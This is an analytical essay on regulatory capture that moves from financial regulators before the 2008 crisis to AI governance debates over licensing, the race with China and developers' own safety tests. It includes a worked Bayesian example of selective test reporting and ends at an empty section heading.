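Three years before Buiter's lecture, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a paper at the same symposium. He argued that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, partly because it rewarded managers for taking risks that seldom go wrong but are ruinous when they do. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, dismissed the premise as largely misguided, and other attendees defended the existing approach. Later writers often treat the episode as proof that the regulators had closed their minds.

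The people who rejected Rajan's argument were mostly central bankers and academic economists. Their reaction is good evidence of a professional consensus that suited the banks, but weaker evidence that the banks had created it. An audience that had read the same journals but never dealt with bankers might have reacted the same way.

In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) counted key terms in the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets American interest rates, for every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times in a meeting, while subprime mortgages and the new financial instruments built on them rarely came up before 2007.

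The committee had heard warnings about housing. In June 2005 it received five staff reports on the subject. One economist estimated that houses might be overvalued by up to 20 per cent, and the president of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisors saw the Florida market as an accident waiting to happen. The president of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that prices might be too low. That September, a few weeks after Rajan's lecture, Governor Susan Bies asked about the new markets in mortgage securities. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, responded by proposing a coffee break, and her questions seem to have gone unanswered.

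Golub and colleagues weighed four explanations for this lack of concern: capture by financial interests, Greenspan's free-market ideology, economic models that largely left out finance, and the committee's routines. They put most weight on the routines. Members took turns speaking for about five minutes each and worked towards consensus on a narrow question, the interest rate, so a worry that one member raised seldom gained momentum.

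Their evidence on ideology and academic finance is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. Greenspan accepted that bubbles could occur, and the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information, does not appear in any transcript from 1996 to 2007. But the Fed's main forecasting model ignored the complicated links between housing and the financial system, and in September 2007 its research director admitted that much of what had happened in the markets did not feed into the models. Many officials also believed that cleaning up after a bubble was cheaper than preventing one. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, had defended a similar view in academic papers before he joined the Fed, so he did not need to get it from bankers, though they may have welcomed it.

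The paper's introduction reports no evidence for capture, but its conclusion rules out only outright corruption and calls cognitive capture "much more plausible" because it is consistent with the other three explanations. That consistency makes the hypothesis hard to test, since officials who had absorbed the bankers' outlook and officials who had learned the same economics at university would say similar things in the transcripts.

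Two details count against Buiter's version. He thought the Fed was exposed to capture because it supervised banks, but staff from its supervision division took part in only a handful of committee meetings between 1996 and 2007. In four of the Fed's regular collections of regional business reports from 2005 and 2006, contacts in manufacturing, construction and retail outnumbered those in finance by about seven to one. These collections would not record a private call from a bank's chief executive, and Golub and colleagues note that senior Fed officials had both formal and informal contacts in the industry. Still, the examiners had little opportunity in committee meetings to pass on any views they had absorbed from the banks.

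### Inside the New York Fed

The best evidence about the examiners comes from the New York Fed, which supervised some of the largest banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim of Columbia University to investigate its supervision. According to ProMarket, his internal report described a culture of deference to the banks, which a number of people believed had made supervisors less forceful in finding problems and following them up. ProMarket observes that none of the supervisors seemed to be acting for material gain.

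Beim's review is stronger evidence than Buiter's argument in one respect, because it concerns how supervisors behaved and not only whether a policy was wise. But staff gave these opinions after the crash, when everyone knew which banks had failed and many people were looking for someone to blame. The review also did not compare the New York Fed with a less deferential agency. Staff may also defer to a bank without being culturally captured, because they fear its lawyers, doubt that their managers will support them, or cannot follow its risk models.

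Carmen Segarra's recordings document one such disagreement. The New York Fed hired her to examine the largest institutions and dismissed her shortly afterwards. She sued, alleging that it fired her for finding that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of her secret recordings. In one, her supervisor asks, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Many listeners thought he was protecting the bank, but he may equally have thought that Goldman's policy was inadequate and that "no policy" was an overstatement the bank could easily rebut.

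The recordings concern one bank and one dispute, and one party to that dispute chose when to record. But they are independent of Beim's review. Beim (2014) told a Senate hearing that he had known nothing about Segarra when the journalists interviewed him about his report, and described her as "contrarian and outspoken".

Much of the concern about the New York Fed centred on resident examiners, supervisors who work inside the bank they supervise. *Regulatory Capture of the New York Fed*, from the advocacy group Demos, compared the danger to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages come to sympathise with their captors. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive from another office introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

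One remark proves little, and he may only have meant that he worked in the building. But it fits Kwak's account of the agencies' purposes. Until Congress created the bureau in 2010, none of the main federal bank regulators had consumer protection as its primary task, so people rarely joined them for that reason. The visitors from Washington had come to protect the bank's customers, and the resident examiner may well have felt closer to the bank's staff.

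Supervisors need some of this closeness to learn about the banks, and The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* describes some cultural capture as almost unavoidable. Moving examiners between banks can weaken their attachment to a bank, but it also loses knowledge. The article suggests that rotating and removing expert staff left regulators inattentive while a series of disastrous trades at JPMorgan, known as the "London Whale" affair, grew into a major problem.

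In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed financial supervisors about how far they identified with the financial sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more performed worse as supervisors. This supports Kwak's account of identity with evidence from real supervisors, which the minimal-group experiments could not provide. But the association does not establish that identification caused the poor performance, and supervisors can perform poorly without being lenient towards banks.

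### What the revolving door shows

Many staff moved between the regulatory agencies and the financial industry. From 2009 to mid-2010, while Congress debated and passed financial reform, 148 former employees of the agencies registered as lobbyists. The usual suspicion is that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

Two studies of careers in finance found little support for such a bargain. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public CVs to trace the careers of American banking regulators. They found that movement in both directions between regulators and the private sector was higher when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, regulators would be expected to leave mainly when enforcement was weak. Their preferred explanation is that banks hire people who understand demanding rules. On this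 view, regulators who want a bank job have more reason to make the rules complicated than lax.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of firms' risk fell in the quarter after a former regulator joined. The new employee may have made the firms more cautious, or the firms may have hired one because they had already decided to be more cautious. Either way, one would not expect this pattern if firms were hiring former regulators to protect reckless behaviour.

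These findings weaken the case for material capture more than the case for cultural capture. Kwak argues that movement between agencies and industry makes regulators and lobbyists "the same people" at different points in their careers. Studies of hiring and enforcement do not measure how much an examiner trusts what her former colleagues tell her. But they raise the possibility that former regulators also bring a supervisor's caution into the banks.

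### What voters and politicians wanted

Elected politicians made some of the most important decisions. Congress removed the remaining barriers between commercial and investment banking in 1999 and exempted custom derivatives from federal regulation in 2000. In the ProMarket interview, Kwak pointed out that both the Clinton and Bush administrations loved the growth in home ownership that subprime lending seemed to bring, and that the industry faced no powerful opponent on the issue. A regulator who discouraged these loans would have been opposing a popular policy of both presidents.

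The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly concluded that regulators had lacked political will "in a political and ideological environment that constrained it". Senator Sherrod Brown quoted this conclusion at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014 and blamed "timidity and capture" in Congress as well as the agencies. Money could have contributed to the environment the commission described. The financial sector reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to figures that Pagliari cites. This spending supports the case for material capture of the legislature and makes it harder to argue that the sector won mainly through prestige and friendship.

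Kwak suspected that cultural capture in finance had declined since the crash, and he thought the industry's influence had come to depend more on money. In 2000–2007, he told ProMarket, people in both Washington and New York saw finance as exciting and as the future of the American economy. After the crash, in his view, the industry went back to its old strategy of buying politicians. Regulation became modestly tougher, but lobbyists still won concessions by warning that strict rules would ruin the economy. He cited an exemption for safe mortgages that regulators had defined so broadly that it covered about 95 per cent of all mortgages. He added that nobody could determine whether cultural capture explained any single case of this kind.

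If Kwak is right, officials' sympathy for an industry rises and falls with its prestige, even while they keep meeting its representatives and taking jobs in it. But Kwak only suspected this and did not measure it. Blinder, who had defended the Fed in 2008, later advised regulators to aim for too much regulation to end up with the right amount, ProMarket reports. One can accept this advice without believing in cultural capture, since ordinary lobbying also weakens rules.

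### What finance established

Financial regulators made decisions that served the banks and harmed the public, and ProMarket found no evidence that anyone had paid them to. The evidence that some supervisors deferred to the banks is also reasonably strong, because it comes from colleagues who saw them at work and told Beim about it. Most other claims of capture in finance rest on weak evidence, as Pagliari says of the wider literature. Contact with bankers could plausibly have changed what regulators believed, but nobody observed the same officials before and after that contact.

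The best evidence of closeness, from Beim, Segarra, and Veltrop and de Haan, also concerns supervisors, but other people made the largest decisions. The agency heads who relaxed the rules, the committee that paid little attention to mortgage securities and the legislators who exempted derivatives had other sources for their beliefs. To show that cultural capture helped cause the crisis, a researcher would have to connect the outlook of an examiner in a bank to a decision in Washington, and none of these studies does so.

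## How can capture be told apart from honest persuasion?

Suppose a researcher had interviewed bank regulators every year from 2000 to 2007 and found that their confidence in the banks grew as they spent more time with bankers. That finding would fill the main gap in the evidence from finance, but it would not prove capture. The identification problem is that the bankers might have changed the regulators' minds with good arguments, or with bad ones that a careful person would still have believed at the time.

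Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture determined what a regulator did. Material capture is already hard to identify, because policymakers always cite some reason other than self-interest. Cultural capture is harder to identify, because people may hold any belief for several reasons, and identity, status and relationships mostly help officials accept beliefs that also have a respectable argument behind them. Psychologists can isolate these influences in a laboratory, for instance by assigning status at random, but Kwak doubts that anyone could do this with regulatory policy. He also accepts that regulators before the crisis may simply have found the case for free financial markets convincing.

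A disaster does not prove that regulators were captured either. Kwak compares regulators to an American football team that gambles on gaining the last yard and fails, though the gamble may have been the right decision. He strongly doubts that the financial crisis was bad luck of this kind, but he grants that the outcome alone cannot prove otherwise.

### The standard of proof

Several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with the wishes of the industries they regulate. Carpenter (2014) objects in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few of these studies rule out other explanations. Officials may be representing voters who agree with the industry, they may have sound reasons for giving some firms' concerns more weight, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. Clive Briault, a former British regulator, names two more alternative explanations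 in the title of his chapter in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, "Political Dominance or Collective Intellectual Failure".

To exclude such explanations, Carpenter and Moss propose what they call the "gold standard" for a diagnosis of capture. Anyone who makes the charge should:

- offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest, so defined, and towards the industry's interest;
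- show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same standard as any other. Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did. If neighbours hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before someone murders the father, the police have a reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. Showing that the industry gained from a regulation does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". Stigler's founding article has this weakness. According to Coglianese, its evidence did not rule out the public interest theory that Stigler was trying to overturn.

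Hardly any case meets the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler criticised, comes closest in the United States. In 1975 a senior Justice Department lawyer told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the airlines' role in the Board's policy "remains elusive".

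Closer study has also weakened some well-known accusations of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that there is essentially no evidence for this, and that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, writes that broadcasters were divided and that some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

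The Minerals Management Service is a harder case, because its officials had close friendships with oil company staff and some took bribes and excessive gifts. Yet Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency towards energy production, and Wallach describes a broad public consensus behind that priority. So even when an agency has friendly and corrupt relations with an industry, much of its policy can have other causes. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that changes of political leadership affected enforcement at the federal mine safety agency, in addition to the industry's influence.

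### When people disagree about the public interest

The standard is hardest to apply where reasonable people want different things. On outside testing of AI models, for example, one person may care most about preventing accidents and another about getting useful products to the public quickly. A critic can still offer a defeasible model, such as a rule that the government should require a test whenever it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay would cause. Others could challenge that rule or the critic's estimates, as Carpenter and Moss intend, but the critic cannot make them accept the model.

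A critic may be able to show that a rule moved towards what companies had asked for by comparing its successive drafts with their submissions. Whether it also moved away from the public interest depends on a model of the public interest that her opponents reject. Evidence about the companies' conduct depends much less on this dispute. Letters, meeting records and internal memos can show what the companies did and sometimes what they intended, though not whether officials would have reached the same decision without them. A critic may therefore be able to show influence, but the charge of capture will convince only people who share her view of the public interest. Tai (2019) similarly distinguishes an industry pulling a decision in its direction from a decision that seems to favour the industry but reflects the public's perspective.

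One way to tell them apart is to judge how a policy was made instead of whether it is right. Baxter defines capture as one interest group's "heavily disproportionate influence", to the "improper disadvantage, or exclusion" of other groups that the regulation should also serve or restrain. Researchers can count meetings and submissions without first agreeing on the right policy, but they still have to decide when a disadvantage is improper. They also cannot tell from a count of meetings whether an absent group would have changed anyone's mind.

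In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014), who advises public utility regulators in the United States, considers a regulator captured when she is constantly persuaded by who is speaking and not by the merits of the argument. He classes bribery as corruption, not capture. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, he thinks regulators can bring capture on themselves, so an official who defers to a company that never sought her deference is captured on his definition but not on theirs.

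Hempling's definition suggests asking whether the official would respond differently if the same argument came from someone else. This test does not require agreement about what the public interest is.

### A worked example

An official has to judge whether a new AI model is hazardous. She begins with even odds. A test flags a hazardous model 60 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. The developer runs five tests. Three flag the model, but the developer reports only the two that do not.

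A clean result is more likely from a safe model (90 per cent) than from a hazardous one (40 per cent). It should therefore multiply the odds that the model is hazardous by 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9. A flag should multiply them by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. An official who takes the developer's report at face value calculates:

odds = 1 × 4/9 × 4/9 = 16/81 ≈ 0.198

probability = 0.198 / (1 + 0.198) ≈ 16.5 per cent

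An official who knows that the developer ran five tests and reports only clean results can infer the three flags:

odds = 16/81 × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 42.7

probability = 42.7 / (1 + 42.7) ≈ 98 per cent

The developer has told no lies, but the first official thinks the model is probably safe and the second is nearly certain that it is hazardous. The difference depends entirely on how many tests the developer left out:

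| Tests run | Clean results reported | Flags left out | Probability that the model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 98% |

Leaving out the number of tests is enough to bring the official back to about even odds. Suppose she knows that the developer reports only clean results, but not how many tests it ran, and she thinks two, three, four and five equally likely. Allowing for the different ways each number of tests could produce exactly two clean results, she should put the probability at about 51 per cent. She has learned almost nothing from the report, and her best response is to ask how many tests the developer ran.

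These figures assume that the results are independent. If the five tests were slight variations on a single test, both the three flags and the two clean results would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies. The numbers are only illustrative, but they help distinguish three mistakes that look alike from outside, because in each one an official reads a developer's report and then calls a dangerous model safe.

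An official may not know that she has seen only some of the results. If she believes that the developer ran only two tests, 16.5 per cent is the right answer given that belief. If the developer chose the results to sway her, this is information capture, but she has not adopted the developer's outlook. She will move to 98 per cent when someone tells her about the other three tests.

Another official has read that the developer ran five tests and publishes only clean results, yet she ignores this selection and still puts the risk at 16.5 per cent. This suggests cognitive capture, because she has the information she needs and trusts the developer more than the evidence supports. But she may instead be overworked or bad at statistics. To find out which, one would have to see how she treats a similar report from someone else.

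Suppose a campaign group then runs five separate tests of the same kind on the same model. Two flag it and three find nothing, and the group reports only the two flags. At face value they multiply the odds by 36. An official who allows for the three missing clean results should multiply them by only 36 × (4/9)³, or about 3.2. The table gives the conclusion she would reach from both reports together, starting again from even odds:

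| Treatment of the two reports | Probability that the model is hazardous |
|---|---|
| Corrects both for selection | 99% |
| Takes both at face value | 88% |
| Corrects the campaign group's report but not the developer's | 38% |

An official who believes everybody comes much closer to the right answer than one who doubts only the campaigners. Poor statistical skill cannot explain the 38 per cent, because she made the correction properly for one of the two reports. This double standard is the strongest sign of cognitive capture in the example, although there may be an innocent reason for it. The campaigners may have misreported results before, or their tests may have been worse than the developer's. If so, she should be able to say so, and she should apply the same discount to a developer with a similar record.

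### Five diagnostic questions

Real officials seldom write down probabilities, so an observer needs signs that are easier to see. In ProMarket, Carpenter complained that society had never settled on the warning signs of capture. He suggested an executive order setting out clear criteria, because officials tend to respond when someone reviews their decisions against a known standard. Hempling lists signs that he has noticed among utility regulators. They ask the parties "What do you want?" when they should ask "What do you know?", or they come to treat a company's competitive success as their own objective. These signs concern the habits of agencies. For the beliefs of individual officials, the definitions and the example above suggest five questions:

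1. Is the belief contested outside the industry?
2. Was it acquired through contact with the industry?
3. Does it favour the firms?
4. Is it held to a lower standard of proof than rival views?
5. Has the official made no costly decision against the firms?

If independent experts agree with the industry, the evidence is probably enough to explain why an official does too. Kwak describes the opposite case, where a theory that is wrong or widely disputed becomes accepted within one community. But experts dispute most claims about a new technology, so an official who takes any position will have critics, some of whom will have seen less of the evidence than she has. Independent experts can also be hard to find. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that business interests have captured many academic economists, who depend on companies for data and may hope for seats on their boards.

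The question about contact is meant to identify officials who held their views before they dealt with the industry. But an official who changed her mind after visiting a developer may have done so because the developer had the evidence. Moss and Carpenter take McCarty's model as a warning against inferring capture from an industry's advantage alone.

An industry has little reason to spread a belief that costs it money, so a belief that favours the industry is more likely to result from its influence. But firms also benefit from sound policies, as existing radio stations may have done in 1927. It is also not always obvious what an industry wants. Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco, and Wallach suggests that it may have wanted rules that would hinder new competitors. Anyone alleging capture should therefore say which firms gained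 and what they were asking for at the time.

The official in the example went wrong on the standard of proof. In real cases, an official may be captured if she accepts a company's unpublished results but asks its critics for peer-reviewed studies. But she may have learned from experience that the company's figures are reliable, or the law may require strong evidence to restrict a product and none to leave it alone. If the law does require this, she is right to demand more from anyone who wants a restriction, and the test is whether she would demand as much from a company seeking to restrict a competitor.

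An official's decisions can show how much her view of a company affects her work. If she likes a company and trusts its staff but still delays its product when the evidence is bad, she is not simply acting in its interest. The decision has to significantly hurt the company, since an official could easily make small demands for the sake of appearances. But an official may have made no such decision because she lacks the power, her minister overruled her, or the companies did what she asked voluntarily. These explanations are especially likely for officials who can only advise or test.

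Some of the five answers are stronger evidence of capture than others. Suppose a developer used good evidence to persuade an official of a view that experts still disputed and that happened to suit the company. The belief would be contested, would have come from contact with the industry and would favour the firms, yet nothing improper would have happened. Answering yes to those three questions therefore makes capture possible but hardly more likely than honest persuasion. A double standard of proof is much better evidence, because an official who follows the evidence has little reason to apply one. An absence of decisions costly to the industry is also some evidence, if the official had the power and the occasion to make them. Even if all five answers are yes, they concern only the official's state of mind. A critic who wants to show regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense must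 still show that the public lost and that the industry intended it.

### Is capture only a label for policies one dislikes?

Wallach argues that the word "capture" lets people present accusations of bad faith as neutral social science. They can dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of the industry, perhaps unwitting ones, without explaining why the policy is bad for the public. He thinks Kwak's theory of cultural capture is the best example, because people who apply it debate the case for stricter bank rules on its merits but suggest that those who want looser rules may have been culturally captured.

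Wallach finds the same fault in two other chapters of the volume. Susan Webb Yackee infers from industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence that it captured rulemaking at the Department of Transportation, but Wallach replies that her data would look the same if businesses had won the arguments fairly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar describes the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture, but every former chief counsel of the agency opposed it. The law the FDA relied on would apparently have required a ban on tobacco, so people with no sympathy for tobacco companies could also have objected. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whose chapter Wallach also discusses, wonders whether to retire the term "regulatory capture", since most disputes are now about how strict regulation should be.

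Kwak replies that a cause can operate even if nobody can isolate it. A government that guards only against bribery and similar practices has in effect decided that other kinds of influence are harmless, and he thinks it should make that decision deliberately. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but not for calling a particular official captured. Precautions do not require proof that anyone is guilty, just as a limit on gifts does not require proof that any particular gift changed a decision.

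To distinguish capture from honest persuasion, a critic has to make an accusation that could turn out to be false, such as a claim about how an official handles evidence rather than about the official's conclusions. An agency could remove firms' names from some technical reports before its staff assess them, then compare the results with assessments of similar reports that carry the names. If the names made no difference, the charge of deference would fail. Kwak is probably right that nobody could run an experiment on a whole policy, but this one would be easy to run. The critic should also ask whether officials who share the critic's views defer to campaigners or a rival industry. Some people have accused the Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups, and opposing sides in the AI debate also accuse each other of capture.

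None of this would show whether the policy is right. An official who deferred to a developer may have reached the correct answer by a bad method, so Wallach's main demand stands, and a critic still has to argue against the policy itself. Where nobody can observe how an official treats evidence from different sources, the charge of capture cannot be tested, and the only useful argument is about the policy itself.

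## What would a captured AI official believe?

An agency that hides companies' names from its staff can find out whether they defer to a company, but anyone who alleges capture must also say what the company wanted them to believe. In finance this was fairly easy. The large banks mostly wanted lighter supervision, so one would expect a regulator who thought like a banker to supervise lightly. In AI, critics allege capture both when governments plan strict rules and when they abandon them. Their accusations involve three different sets of beliefs:

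- **The licensing view:** frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, so governments should license the largest models or regulate them strictly.
- **The race view:** rivalry with China and the need for economic growth rule out binding rules.
- **The company-testing view:** developers' own safety frameworks and tests are an adequate basis for oversight.

An official could combine the company-testing view with either of the others, but she could hardly hold both the licensing view and the race view.

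### Danger as a reason for licences

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more computing power than any before them. An article in Lawfare welcomed the order but argued that governments must also control how companies develop and release such models, which it said had less public oversight than the construction of an apartment building. People with no stake in a developer hold this view too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

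By July 2026 all three executives had published detailed proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body like FINRA, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of entering the market.

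Such rules would mainly help companies that already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to satisfy them. They could also favour companies that keep their models closed over those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Amodei has argued that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or update its safeguards after release. A licence that required either ability would amount to a ban on open release.

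Critics made the charge of capture early. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that the biggest technology companies hoped to trigger strict regulation with the idea that AI could make humans extinct, Business Insider reported. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he says they wanted to avoid competing with open-source models. Futurism quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

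The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in 2023 using an older theory, "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold more when the shops were shut. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this account, a company may profit when an official accepts a sincere argument from someone with nothing to gain. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that would be capture only if the company had also worked to bring it about.

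As White House AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and said it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rebutted the charge, and Reid Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) suggests that people who want AI to develop faster find it convenient to see safety talk as merely a commercial tactic. By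 August 2026 Sacks had left the post but was still making the accusation (Fortune, 2026).

Most of these accusers had interests at stake. Meta released open-weight models while LeCun worked there, and venture capitalists own stakes in startups that licensing might burden. These interests do not make them wrong, just as developers' interest in licensing does not make its supporters wrong about the danger. The accusers offer plenty of evidence about who would gain, but little about whether company influence led any official to believe in catastrophic risk.

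Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, makes the most careful case that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power, safety rules could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller developers and the public. Metcalf presents this as a call for caution, and it is a reason to draft safety rules carefully. His argument does not show that capture has happened, and the same conditions could help companies that want no rules.

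A dispute in Massachusetts shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from the rules it supports. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a state bill on frontier safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and civil penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI's had none of these. Anthropic was therefore supporting rules that would impose costs on itself, but a rich company may gladly accept such costs if they hurt its rivals more. Testing that explanation would require looking at which companies the bill covered. A bill that applied only to developers of the largest models would exempt most startups, but not a rival that released a frontier model with open weights.

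### Fellows paid for by a philanthropist

Officials can also hear the licensing view from people who don't work for developers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from the harms AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes, and would encourage licensing rules that suited the leading companies.

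The funder had ties to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Carpenter and Moss allow that an activist group can distort regulation for its own ends, so a movement's influence can be a problem even when it is not industry capture. It is capture by the AI industry only if developers used the fellowships to get the policies they wanted, or if the funder backed them to protect its investments. A philanthropist who sincerely feared extinction would have paid for the same fellows without owning any shares. The funder's ties to the developers create a conflict of interest that it should disclose, but they do not establish its motive.

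The fellows are also poor examples of cultural capture, since many of them presumably cared about AI risk before they arrived. If anyone changed their beliefs, it was the legislators and officials the fellows worked for. Politico also reported in December 2023 that companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A critic who objects to one programme and ignores the other applies the double standard that the fourth diagnostic question is meant to catch.

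### The race with China

An official with the race view thinks binding rules would slow American or British companies while Chinese ones caught up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight and dominating AI. He thinks many policymakers around the world have embraced it since 2022. He sees AI's national security dangers as real but thinks they call for stronger regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as hostile to innovation, and a "total reversal" in the US federal stance.

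Nearly every developer would save money if officials held the race view. Companies that had spent little on safety would benefit most, as would Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of all kinds. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, provide some evidence of how widespread the supporting arguments are. They listed 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and found 249 cases in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to evade or reinterpret laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

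These figures show that such claims were common in the coverage of those events, not that companies had changed anyone's mind. An official who says that regulation stifles innovation may have believed it since university. *Law Proofing the Future* reaches a similar conclusion without any sympathy for large technology companies. It argues that legislators cannot gather enough information to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, and that the "Googles and Facebooks of the world" would end up shaping the rules. It recommends relying on existing general law, such as liability for harm. So the fear of capture can lead someone to oppose new rules for AI.

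An official can worry about China without holding the race view, which rejects binding rules at home in order to stay ahead of China. All three executives whose proposals Axios compared wanted the United States to set the terms of global regulation, and Amodei has cited Chinese competition as a reason for tighter controls on chips. An official who does hold the race view should be able to explain why a particular rule, such as a test before release, would make her country lose its lead. If she has accepted a company's estimate of the delay the rule would cause without checking it, that would be better evidence of capture than her worry about China.

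### The companies' own tests

Several developers have published frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more capable. These usually contain "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to adopt certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has levels modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. An official with the company-testing view sees these commitments as a sensible substitute for law, at least for now.

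Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that such frameworks can help companies avoid binding rules. They describe a loop in which companies present their tests as rigorous enough for governments to rely on voluntary commitments based on them, but too "nascent" to write into law. Companies and governments then call for more research on testing, which makes the tests look more authoritative and so supports the voluntary commitments. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in its 2023 response to a US government request for comment. In 2024 Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in response to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models.

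Yew and Judge compare this with backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one. They also point to who funds the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers working on evaluation, and Meta has funded university research on testing language models. In finance, banks that sold bonds paid agencies to rate them, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate the bonds highly. Hassabis's proposed standards body would raise a similar worry if it depended on money from the companies whose models it reviewed.

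This argument is about what the frameworks do for companies, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests fail to protect the public. A test can also be both useful and immature. It may be good enough to show a company when to be careful, while a law that froze it for ten years could do harm. The problem arises when an official treats a clean result as strong enough to reassure the public but a bad result as too uncertain to justify a restriction. That is the same mistake as correcting only the campaigners' report, and an observer can check for it by comparing her responses to clean and bad results.

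The company-testing view would benefit developers that already have safety teams and published frameworks, and those that would rather keep testing voluntary. But Axios reports that all three executives now want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, which it calls a break with the industry's old practice of reporting on itself. An official who absorbed Amodei's position in 2024 would have been wary of prescriptive law, while one who absorbed it in 2026 would want an agency that can block releases.

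### The developers disagree

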